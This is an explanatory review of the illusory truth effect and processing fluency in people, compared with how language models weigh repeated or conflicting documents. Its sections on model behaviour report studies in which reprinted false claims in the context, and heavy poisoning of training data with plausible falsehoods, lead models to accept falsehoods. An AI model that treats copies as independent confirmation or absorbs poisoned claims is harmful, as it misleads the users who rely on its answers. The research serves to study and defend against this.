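# Illusory truth and fluency in people, and in language models that read conflicting sources

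## How people judge truth and how models read conflicting documents

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, even without new evidence. Psychologists have studied it since 1977. Most explain it by processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information and the feeling that accompanies it. A repeated statement is easier to read, and the reader mistakes that ease for a sign of truth. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now read documents on people's behalf, and several experiments find that they also favour text that appears more than once. Repetition shifts judgments in the same direction in people and models, but how much else the two findings have in common is an open question.

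Suppose someone wants to know when a company called Aldmoor Instruments was founded. A search turns up three pages. One gives the year as 1968, another gives 1974, and the third is a word-for-word reprint of the first. None cites a source, and nothing else on the pages favours either year.

A careful reader should come away undecided. The reprint would give 1968 whether or not that year is right, because whoever made it copied a text without looking into the company's history. Suppose only these two years are possible, both start out equally likely, and an independent page is right 65% of the time. One page against one leaves the odds even. A reader who counts the reprint as a second independent source multiplies the odds for 1968 by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and ends up 65% sure of that year.

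Real pages are often only partly independent. Two journalists may both start from the company's brochure and then each check part of it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite a standard formula for estimates with normally distributed errors, in which *k* sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Two sources are worth two at ρ = 0, about 1.33 at ρ = 0.5, and one at ρ = 1, as with the reprint. A founding year is not that kind of estimate, but the same pattern holds for the yes-or-no reports that Shao and colleagues study. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports when the correlation is 0, 1.70 when it is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when it is 1.

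People and models both tend to depart from this. People who have seen the 1968 claim before rate it, on average, as slightly truer than a comparable new claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested models in nearly the same situation, using small tables about fictional people and organisations and showing one table twice. All 13 models leaned towards the repeated table even when the other one came from a government source, and they leaned more strongly when neither table had a named source. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and not every system behaves this way. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro false claims about invented people, with no opposing document. The model accepted 64% of them after one report and 76% after three identical reprints, a difference that chance could explain.

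### The standard experiment with people

The usual experiment has an exposure phase, a delay and a test. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran it with 567 participants. In the exposure phase, each participant read 64 trivia statements, half of them true, and sorted them by topic, such as geography or sport. The sorting made sure that participants read the statements without being asked whether they were true, which can make people sceptical and shrink the effect later on. Participants took a test immediately, then again after a day, a week and a month. In each test, they rated a mix of 16 statements from the exposure phase and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

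Henderson and colleagues tested 240 statements on a separate group of people and kept the 128 rated nearest the middle of the scale, so that few participants would know the answers. The statements included the correct name for the area between the eyebrows and a false length for a galactic year (2,500 Earth years). The researchers also rotated the statements, so that those repeated for some participants were new for others. A difference in ratings between repeated and new statements then reflects the repetition rather than the wording.

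The illusory truth effect is the gap between how true people rate repeated statements and how true they rate new ones. Some studies instead compare a person's ratings of the same statement at exposure and at test. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect at a little over a third of a standard deviation across 182 studies, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

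In this design, a participant would read that Aldmoor Instruments was founded in 1968, among dozens of other statements, and rate the claim a week later without seeing the page that gives 1974. The experiment therefore measures belief in one claim, whereas the search for Aldmoor's founding year requires choosing between two. A person could rate 1968 as slightly truer because they had read it before and still choose 1974 when given a decent reason.

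### How a language model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a few digits. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "The founding year of Aldmoor Instruments is", most of the probability would go to tokens that can begin a year, and how it divides among them depends on the information available to the model.

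A language model can draw on two sources of information. One is the context, which is all the text given to the model in one session (instructions, documents and the conversation so far). The other is parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state without a document, from its trained weights (the numbers adjusted in training). Most models can say when a famous company was founded from parametric knowledge alone, but they have no such knowledge of an invented company. Schuster and colleagues therefore used fictional entities, so that any preference between the two tables must come from the context.

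Where a model does have parametric knowledge, a document shifts an existing set of probabilities and does not write on a blank page. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, put this into a formula. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before any evidence and *p*(*y*) its probability afterwards. For a document that proposes answer *v* in place of *y*,

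log [*p*(*v*)/*p*(*y*)] = *w* · log [*q*(*v*)/*q*(*y*)] + *t*,

where *t* is the push from the document and *w* is the weight that the model's earlier leaning keeps. A reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, has *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. Those models discounted their own earlier answers more than they should have as soon as someone handed them a candidate. A document with the wrong founding year could thus do more damage than its reliability warrants, at least if the result carries over from sums to facts about companies.

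Researchers can measure a model's preference from its probabilities, without having it write an answer. Schuster and colleagues label the two candidate answers A and B, take the model's probability for each letter, and compute *P*(A)/[*P*(A) + *P*(B)]. A value of 0.5 means no preference. They run each question in both orders because models often favour an answer for its position alone. The method detects preferences too small to change the written answer, but it omits the answer a careful reader would give about Aldmoor, that the pages do not settle the question. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts without repetition, seven of the 13 models gave it less than 5% of the probability, and only one gave it more than half.

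Any comparison with people also depends on how the models were trained. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers make a tuned model, the kind the public uses, by training a base model further on instructions or on human ratings of its answers. All 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* are tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether their lean towards repeated text came from learning to predict text or from the later training.

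Second, a model has no memory between sessions, because reading a document does not change its weights. If a user shows it the 1968 page on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday, it retains nothing from the page. Products that appear to remember earlier sessions generally store notes and add them to the context of the next session, where the model reads them like any other text.

### How conflicting documents reach a model

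Documents usually get into the context through retrieval-augmented generation. A user asks a question, a search step finds relevant passages on the web or in a company's files, and software pastes the best matches into the context for the model to answer from. The prompt in *RAG-Stress* (2026), a study of how far models rely on retrieved evidence, has a typical layout, with the question first and a list of numbered passages after it. The strict version of its instructions makes the documents the primary source of truth even if they appear mistaken, while the soft version lets the model prefer its own knowledge where the documents contradict well-known facts. Neither version specifies which document to follow when two conflict.

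Such clashes are common because a search step selects passages for their relevance to the question, and equally relevant passages can disagree. Schuster and colleagues list ambiguous names, outdated documents and false or misleading information as causes. All of these could apply to Aldmoor. There might be two firms of that name, or an old page might repeat a date the company has since corrected.

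Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, reproduced the process with contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They turned each question into a "yes" statement and a "no" statement, searched Google for both, and took the 512-token passage from each page that best matched the question. The model then read one passage from each side and had to answer yes or no. The models in that study are now several generations old. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used 1,635 questions with about nine passages each, split almost evenly between the two answers. Neither study gave the models web addresses or publication dates. Omitting them keeps attention on the text, but it also removes the clues a person would use to notice that two pages have the same owner, or that one came out a day after the other.

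A search may return the same report more than once. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers under the same owner or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles. Some systems keep only one passage per source before the model reads anything, which would remove the reprint in the Aldmoor case, but reworded copies are harder to remove.

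### Exposure in context and exposure in training

A model can be exposed to the claim about 1968 through context exposure, where the claim is in the text the model is reading, or through training exposure, where the claim was in the data from which the model learned its weights. Both can involve repetition, and writers on the subject sometimes switch between them without saying so.

Training exposure is, in the main respect, the one that resembles a person's earlier encounter with a claim. When Henderson and colleagues tested people after a month, the participants could no longer see the original statement, and only their memory of it could affect the rating. The same is true of a claim in a model's training data. In context exposure, both copies are still there when the model answers, and it can draw on either directly, like a person with all three Aldmoor pages spread out on a desk.

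Training also differs from the human experiments in dose. A participant reads a statement once, in a few seconds. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the training text better, and studies of false claims in training tend to use a great deal of them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of models on plausible falsehoods and saw over 55% of answers flip from correct to false, but at a poisoning level of 50% to 100%. That is much more exposure than a single reading of a trivia statement. The closest match to the human experiment in dose and timing is a claim that appears early in a conversation and again a little later. This matches only the immediate test, because no effect remains to be measured a day or a month after the session ends.

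Repetition in the context and repetition in training data can also have different effects. Metales and colleagues report that when the context held three reprints of a claim about an invented person instead of one report, the share of lies that Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted rose from 6% to 71%. They also simulated a model that keeps training on a stream of news. It absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained on each claim only at its first report, a difference within the range of chance. The 83% figure needs some caution because the simulation kept feeding accepted claims back into training, so the model could train again on a claim it had supposedly learned once. Still, the effect of copies in the context doesn't tell us what copies do in training data.

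### Behaviour, cause and prediction

The claim that language models show the illusory truth effect can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that repetition without new evidence moves the answers of people and models in the same direction. Schuster and colleagues claim about this much when they call their result a "correlate" of the human effect. Naphade calls the model result illusory truth, because paraphrases of a single document changed the answers of four models in 70% to 77% of cases, while distinct documents did so in only 63% to 68%. But where an answer did change, it took more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5). Whether repetition has more effect than real support therefore depends on the measure. The standard human experiment does not test this, because it compares old statements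 with new ones.

A shared cause is a much stronger claim. Suppose two people both settle on 1968, one because the year feels familiar and the other because two pages give it and seem to be independent sources. Telling them about the reprint should correct the second person but may do little for the first. Metales and colleagues tried this on models, with a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, went on accepting the claims about as often as before. Fluency might explain this, but a model that simply reproduces whatever recurs in its context would also ignore the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note, although it had accepted 64% of them on a single report without one. It did not count the copies as one source either; the note seems to have worked as a warning against the claim. Testing for fluency itself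 requires a measurable stand-in for ease of reading in a model, usually perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text.

The third claim is that human findings predict what models will do. This could hold without any shared cause, since models learn from human writing and might imitate its habits. It could also fail even where people and models seem to behave alike. A fair test is to take a condition known to change the effect in people and try it on a model. For example, Ye and colleagues confirm that people who judge a statement's truth when they first see it show a smaller effect afterwards. If that carries over, a model that has to assess the first Aldmoor page before it sees the reprint should lean less towards 1968.

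The newest models' responses to instructions do not fit the human pattern well. Henderson and colleagues note that the effect persists in people even after a warning to avoid it. Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once, and in one condition both gave almost exactly the answer the rule requires in all 744 cases. However, the models had an easier task than the people did, because every report was labeled with its source and the prompt gave the reliability of the reports as a number.

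## How repetition raises belief in people

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first experiment on the illusory truth effect in 1977. They gave the same college students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked how confident the students were that each statement was true or false. According to the encyclopedia article *Illusory truth effect*, 20 statements appeared on all three lists, and the other 40 on each list appeared only once. The students were unlikely to know whether the statements were true. The statements included the true claim that lithium is the lightest metal and the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, report that truth ratings of the repeated statements rose from each session to the next, as much for false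 statements as for true ones.

This design allows both a within-items comparison, between one statement's ratings at exposure and at test, and a between-items comparison, between repeated and new statements in a single test. If students' ratings rise over a month regardless of repetition, the within-items comparison includes that rise in the repetition effect. The between-items comparison removes it, because ratings of new statements rise too, but requires repeated and new statements that are equally believable to begin with. It may also show a larger effect when people rate both kinds of statement in one mixed list, where the difference in familiarity is easier to feel. Hassan and Barber used a mixed list partly for that reason.

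In a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.39 standard deviations for within-items comparisons (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49) and 0.50 for between-items comparisons (0.43 to 0.57). Ye and colleagues more recently estimated it at 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for small-study effects, using 366 effect sizes from 31,184 participants. The correction may account for some of the drop from 0.50. The studies also vary widely, and Ye and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the type of statement, the instructions at first exposure, the presence of cues to the truth, and how long each statement stayed on screen the first time.

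The effect is modest in raw terms. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues rated repeated statements 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. The gap of 0.38 points is a little over a quarter of the standard deviation of the individual ratings. Henderson and colleagues also looked at 17 studies published since 2010 that used similar scales, and found an average gap of 0.45 points, with a range from 0.13 to 1.30. These are averages over many people and statements. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch note that attempts to link the size of the effect to a person's abilities or personality have given mixed results. They add that no such link can replicate unless researchers can measure the effect reliably in one person.

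### How much each repetition adds

Most experiments show a statement only once before the test, so they reveal little about claims that people encounter ten or twenty times. Hassan and Barber varied the number of showings. In their first experiment, 51 people rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, each shown one, three, five, seven or nine times in a shuffled sequence. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment, with 57 younger adults, went up to 27 showings. The average truth ratings were as follows.

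| Showings before the test | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Showing people a statement once before the test raised the average by 0.51 points in the first experiment. The next eight showings together added 0.42, or about 0.05 each. In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52, and the last 18 added 0.09, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

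Hassan and Barber call this curve logarithmic. If *n* is the number of earlier showings, the rating would be *a* + *b* · log(1 + *n*), so belief rises by the same amount each time 1 + *n* doubles. For each participant, they correlated the ratings with the number of showings and with its logarithm. The average correlation was higher for the logarithm, at 0.52 against 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second.

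That is good evidence against a straight line, but it does not show that the curve is logarithmic rather than some other curve that flattens. On an exact logarithmic curve, going from no showing to one should add as much as going from one to three, or from three to seven. The observed changes were 0.51, 0.24 and −0.02. Belief seems to level off sooner than the formula implies, and these numbers give little support to the suggestion that further repetitions would keep raising it forever by ever smaller amounts. The experiments also used only true statements. The first session lasted about an hour, and Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom made their participants less attentive and may have enlarged the effect.

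Repetition can lower belief in a claim when people suspect it is meant to persuade them. Koch and Zerback (2013) placed the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, where it appeared one, three, five or seven times. According to Hassan and Barber's summary, repetition made the claim more believable but also led readers to suspect an attempt at persuasion, which lowered their belief. Readers have no such reason for suspicion when they see trivia statements repeated in a shuffled list.

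The effect of repetition can also reverse without any persuasion. The mere exposure effect, in which repetition raises liking or other ratings, is not specific to truth. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis that found that liking grows up to about 62 exposures and then declines. Their own experiments stopped at 27 exposures, so they cannot show whether truth ratings would eventually fall too.

### How long the effect lasts

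Dechêne and colleagues found no reliable link between the size of the effect and the delay before the test. Their between-items estimates, which Henderson and colleagues reproduce, were 0.48 for tests on the same day, 0.43 for tests within a week and 0.48 for longer delays. This was puzzling because every leading explanation involves memory, which changes with time. The effect should fade if a statement seems true because it feels familiar or reads easily, but grow if people forget where they read it and come to credit it to a better source.

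The studies compared in the meta-analysis differed in many ways besides the delay, but Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at all four intervals. Each repeated statement appeared in only one of the four tests, so an extra reading the day after exposure could not raise belief in a statement tested after a week.

The effect appeared at every interval, including one month, and shrank as the delay grew. Across the four tests, the odds that a participant rated a statement above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for a repeated statement as for a new one. Compared with the immediate test, that odds ratio was over a third smaller after a day and about half as large after a week. Because the design holds the participants, statements and task constant, it is better evidence on delay than the flat pattern in the meta-analysis. The effect on someone who reads the 1968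 claim about Aldmoor Instruments this morning should be strongest today, though a small effect may remain in a month.

### Claims that hardly anyone believes

The evidence on whether repetition raises belief in absurd claims, as well as uncertain ones, has shifted. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested invented news headlines that had circulated during the 2016 US presidential election. Participants believed headlines more if they had seen them before, even when the headlines clashed with their politics or carried a warning label. Repetition did not seem to raise belief in extremely implausible statements in that study, but Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) reported an effect even for statements such as "The earth is a perfect square".

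The two results are easier to reconcile given that the same change in odds shifts fewer ratings near the ends of the scale. Suppose repetition multiplies the odds of a favourable rating by 1.8, the average effect that Henderson and colleagues found. If half of participants would rate a new statement favourably, about 64% would do so after repetition. If only 2% would, the figure rises to about 3.5%, a change so small that an ordinary experiment could easily miss it. A null result for an absurd claim, such as that the earth is square, is therefore weak evidence that repetition has no effect on belief in it, though it does suggest that a few repetitions will not persuade many people.

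### Whether knowledge protects people

A claim that someone knows to be false isn't necessarily implausible. "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" is plausible enough, but many people learned at school that the Pacific is larger. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that such knowledge would block the effect.

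In one experiment, 39 participants marked 176 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were true. Half were about facts that most people know, according to general-knowledge norms, and half were about obscure facts. One of the obscure statements falsely gave Billy the Kid's last name as Garrett. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, a statistical paper that reuses the data, explains that participants had read half of the statements in an earlier phase. Repetition made people more likely to answer "true" even when the statement contradicted common knowledge.

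Fazio and colleagues then asked how a person arrives at such an answer. They compared two models that represent answering as a branching path, and estimated how often people take each branch. Both models use three probabilities. *K* is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge and answers correctly; *F* is the probability that the person relies on fluency and answers "true"; and *G* is the probability of guessing "true" when neither happens. The models differ only in whether retrieving knowledge or relying on fluency comes first.

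In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and fall back on fluency only if the search fails. The probability of answering "true" to a false statement is then

(1 − *K*) · [*F* + (1 − *F*) · *G*].

In the fluency-first model, an easy statement gets the answer "true" before the person consults any knowledge, and the probability becomes

*F* + (1 − *F*) · (1 − *K*) · *G*.

For true statements the order makes no difference, because knowledge and fluency both lead to "true". The two formulas for false statements differ by exactly *F* · *K*, so the models make different predictions only when people know a statement is false and repetition has made it fluent. If *K* = 0.6, *G* = 0.5, and *F* is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones, both models predict that 20% of people will accept the false statement when it is new. After repetition, the knowledge-first model predicts 24%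 and the fluency-first model predicts 36%.

The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data well and the knowledge-first model did not, so Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, point out that this conclusion depends on the original models' assumption that people have equal knowledge of true and false statements. But a false statement can be harder to recognise as false than its true counterpart is to recognise as true. For example, the claim that the Mediterranean is the largest ocean is obviously false, but more people will hesitate over the same claim about the Atlantic.

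Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the 2015 data, letting *K*, the probability of retrieving the answer, differ between true and false statements. The knowledge-first model then fitted well, with *K* at 0.68 for well-known truths and 0.26 for the corresponding falsehoods. In this model, repetition can only affect people who fail to retrieve the answer, which on these figures is 32% for a truth and 74% for a falsehood. Repetition will therefore raise acceptance of "known" falsehoods more than twice as much as acceptance of known truths. This looks like fluency overriding knowledge, even though nobody who retrieved the answer changed it.

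Schmidt and Heck also ran three new experiments. They told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. This should change how people guess but not what they know, which helps the analysis separate the two. The table shows the average share of "true" answers across the three experiments and both conditions, weighting each group equally.

| Type of statement | New | Repeated |
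|---|---|---|
| Well-known, true | 77% | 81% |
| Well-known, false | 21% | 31% |
| Obscure, true | 53% | 61% |
| Obscure, false | 41% | 51% |

Repetition raised acceptance of well-known and obscure falsehoods by about the same amount. It also made people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as the fluency-first model predicts. However, Schmidt and Heck could not reject the knowledge-first model once they allowed for unequal knowledge.

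The order of the two steps therefore remains unsettled, but on either model repetition raises belief in well-known falsehoods. The models differ on whose answers change. For example, a former Aldmoor employee might once have learned that the firm dates from 1974 and then keep reading 1968. On the knowledge-first model, the repetition can sway her only when she fails to recall 1974. On the fluency-first model, she may accept 1968 without checking her memory, even if she would have answered correctly when asked directly for the date. More knowledge would protect her on the first model, but on the second she would also need some prompt to use it.

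Measuring knowledge is a further complication. Norms record what most people know, so a particular participant may not know that a "known" falsehood is false. Testing each participant at the end avoids that problem, but the repeated falsehoods may have changed the answers by then. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, therefore tested knowledge before the experiment began, and still found that repetition raised belief in falsehoods that contradicted what participants knew.

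This vulnerability differs little between childhood and early adulthood. Fazio's team compared children of 5 and 10 with adults, most of them undergraduates. *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (Vanderbilt University, 2020) describes similar effects in all three groups and no protection from prior knowledge in any of them. The effect may grow later in adulthood. Hassan and Barber found a larger gap in judged truth between repeated and new statements among their older participants, although their first experiment had only 51 people and none over 55.

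### Judging truth at first exposure

The illusory truth effect depends more on what people do when they first see a claim than on most features of the claim itself. The effect shrinks or disappears if they judge whether the claim is true at that point instead of sorting it by topic. Brashier and colleagues (2020) had participants act as fact-checkers when they first saw the claims and found a smaller effect afterwards, at least when participants knew enough to check them.

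Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, ran two experiments that differed only in this respect. Participants saw 60 statements about products from invented brands, each for at least five seconds. Labels marked some statements as advertising and others as summaries of scientific studies. After about a minute of simple arithmetic, participants rated the truth of those 60 statements and 60 new ones.

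In the first experiment, 527 people only read the statements at first, and later rated the repeated ones as clearly truer than the new ones. In the second, 519 people judged the truth of each statement when they first saw it. Their later ratings of repeated and new statements did not differ significantly, although the sample was large enough to detect a small effect. Advertising made up 20% of the statements for some participants and 60% for others, but this made no significant difference in either experiment. Bell and colleagues ran the reading and judging tasks as separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other, but both samples came from the same provider and had the same average age.

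The result is more surprising because the brands did not exist. Participants could not have known whether a statement was true, so they cannot have escaped the effect by spotting errors and remembering the corrections. Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a statement mentally tag it as "true" or "false" and sometimes recall the tag later, so they rely less on how easily the statement reads. In the second experiment, advertising statements received slightly lower ratings at the test than other repeated statements, which fits this explanation, but the difference was tiny and was not reliable in the first experiment. A simpler possible explanation is that people remember roughly what rating they gave and try to be consistent.

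A lighter prompt to think about truth helps less. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) gave participants largely unknown information as questions, which raise the issue of whether something is true without requiring an answer. Across three experiments, this reduced the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it.

Judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it protects people from the illusory truth effect only for a while. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) asked participants to make this judgment and found no effect after ten minutes, but a clear one after a week. People seem to forget their judgments before the effect of repetition fades. This may also explain a result in the meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. In within-items comparisons, which always require a truth rating at first exposure, the estimated effect was 0.25 for tests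 on the same day and 0.44 for later ones, although chance could explain the difference. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's students also judged every statement each time they saw it, but they had two weeks to forget their earlier judgments, which would explain why the study still found the effect.

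## How ease of processing raises belief in people

When people see a statement a second time, they read it faster, may remember having seen it, and have already connected its parts in memory. Any of these could make the statement seem truer. The fluency account attributes the increase in belief to the ease of reading.

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the process in three steps. First, an earlier encounter makes the statement easier to process. Second, the person feels that ease. Third, if they do not recognise the statement, they take the feeling as evidence that it is true. For example, someone who reads for the second time that Aldmoor Instruments dates from 1968, but has forgotten the first time, can attribute that ease only to the claim itself.

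Independent evidence supports the first two steps. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach cite, words emerged slowly from behind a visual mask, and people identified them sooner if they had seen them before. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes a study in which people read groups of three words while electrodes recorded their facial muscles. When the words belonged together, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed, which suggests that easy processing is mildly pleasant.

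The feeling of ease seems to matter most when it is unexpected. Whittlesea and Williams (1998) showed people real words, easily pronounced invented words such as HENSION, and hard-to-pronounce invented words such as STOFWUS. In a later memory test, people processed the real words fastest, but they most often falsely remembered seeing the easy invented words. People expect to read real words easily, but the ease of reading HENSION is surprising, and they apparently attributed it to having seen the word before. People can similarly mistake ease for truth when they judge whether a statement is true.

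If ease of processing itself raises belief, its source should not matter. Schwarz (2018) argues that ease can affect judgments of truth even when it comes from something incidental to the statement. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several such influences, including handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Clear type neither adds evidence for a claim nor repeats it, so if claims in clear type seem truer, ease can raise belief without repetition. That would not show how much of the repetition effect is due to ease.

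### Colour contrast

Reber and Schwarz (1999) ran the best-known test in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They had 229 undergraduates judge the truth of 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in colours that were either easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often.

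The difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of Dechêne and colleagues' lower estimate for the effect of repetition. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) thought that surprise might strengthen the effect. They found that contrast had an especially strong effect when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones, much as the nonword HENSION stands out among unpronounceable ones.

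In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce that result in two online studies, one preregistered. They varied the length of the runs and, in one condition, had participants calibrate the colours first. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected judgments of truth. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

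A faulty manipulation does not easily explain the missing effect, because participants read the high-contrast statements faster. A defender of the fluency account can reply that participants may have read faster without feeling that reading was easier. This is possible, but if reading speed does not show that people felt the ease, testing the account requires a separate measure of that feeling, and a study without one is evidence neither for nor against the account.

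### Rhyme, accents and pictures

Making a claim rhyme changes its sound but barely changes its meaning. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) gave people unfamiliar sayings either in their original rhyming form ("Woes unite foes") or in an unrhymed version ("Woes unite enemies"). People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. The same researchers found this effect again in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), where people rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks". The effect shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate a saying's wording from its content.

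The effect of the caution fits the fluency account, since people who know where a feeling comes from have a reason to discount it. Another finding from the 1999 study fits less well: participants found the rhymed and unrhymed versions equally easy to understand, so ease of comprehension can't explain the difference. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed that people judge truth partly by beauty, hence the reference to Keats. Schwarz sees less conflict between this proposal and the fluency account, because he thinks the experience of beauty also depends on ease of processing.

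Later work has extended the finding but has not settled its cause. Filkuková and Klempe (2013) found that people rated rhyming advertising slogans as more trustworthy than unrhymed ones, although trusting a slogan differs somewhat from believing a claim. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2022) reported higher accuracy ratings for statements whose second half reverses the order of the first, as in "beauty is truth, truth beauty". Such statements may be easy to process, but they are also elegant and may sound like received wisdom, either of which could explain the higher ratings.

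A foreign accent can make speech harder to process. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) found that people judged trivia statements as less true when they heard them from someone with a foreign accent. The speakers were only reciting statements that a native speaker had supplied, so doubts about the speakers' knowledge should not have mattered. When Lev-Ari and Keysar told listeners about this difficulty, the listeners corrected for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

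This finding has not held up consistently. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* describes an experiment that combined accents with the standard repetition design and analysed data from 60 participants. It found no overall effect of accent, and repetition raised truth ratings by the same amount for native and foreign accents. If effortful listening lowers belief, one might expect repetition to raise ratings more for foreign accents, which are harder to follow. However, 60 participants are too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Reber and Schwarz found for colour.

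Pictures can help a reader understand what a claim is about without giving any evidence for it. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that such photographs changed truth ratings when people saw some claims with photographs and some without, but not when one group saw photographs with every claim and another group saw none. This fits the idea that people notice ease only when it differs from what they expect. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, pictures had no effect, even though they presumably made the statements easier to process. Participants relied instead on whether an expert or a layperson had made the statement, so a feeling of ease may have little influence when readers have a better basis for judgment.

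### Other explanations of the repetition effect

Repetition raises belief far more reliably than any of these manipulations. Schmidt and Heck also describe the effect of repetition as very robust and the results for visual contrast as mixed. Repetition may ease processing more than a change of colour does, or it may also raise belief in ways unrelated to ease.

One of these is recognition. People may recall having seen the 1968 claim before and treat that as support for it. Brown and Nix (1996) found some evidence of this. After a long delay, people judged a statement more likely to be true if they recognised it. In *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010) likewise argue that retrieving a claim from memory can produce the effect.

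Begg and colleagues (1992) showed that repetition can raise belief in a statement even when people do not remember its source. They played statements in a male or a female voice and told participants that one voice said only true things and the other only false things. Later, participants judged statements from the false voice to be true more often than new statements. Anyone who remembered both the statement and the voice should have rejected it, but participants might have recognised the statement and forgotten the voice, so the experiment does not rule out recognition as the cause. Reber and Unkelbach note that repetition also raises belief in statements that people fail to recognise, which is a stronger reason to look beyond recognition.

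A more radical view does not involve any feeling. As *Illusory implications* explains, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people believe any idea they entertain by default, and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. Someone reading about 1968 would then believe what they read unless they made the effort to reject it. This could explain why people do better when they judge a statement's truth at first sight. It does not explain why the colour of a statement matters, since the students in Reber and Schwarz's experiment had entertained all the statements in the same way.

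The most developed rival to the fluency account is the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom (2017). On this theory, people judge a statement by whether they have something in memory for each of its terms and whether those memories fit together. The claim that Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night* in Saint-Rémy has three such terms: a painter, a picture and a town. Someone who has never connected the picture with the town makes the link on first reading. On second reading, the claim matches the link already in memory. The theory attributes the rise in belief to this match, whereas the fluency account attributes it to a feeling of ease.

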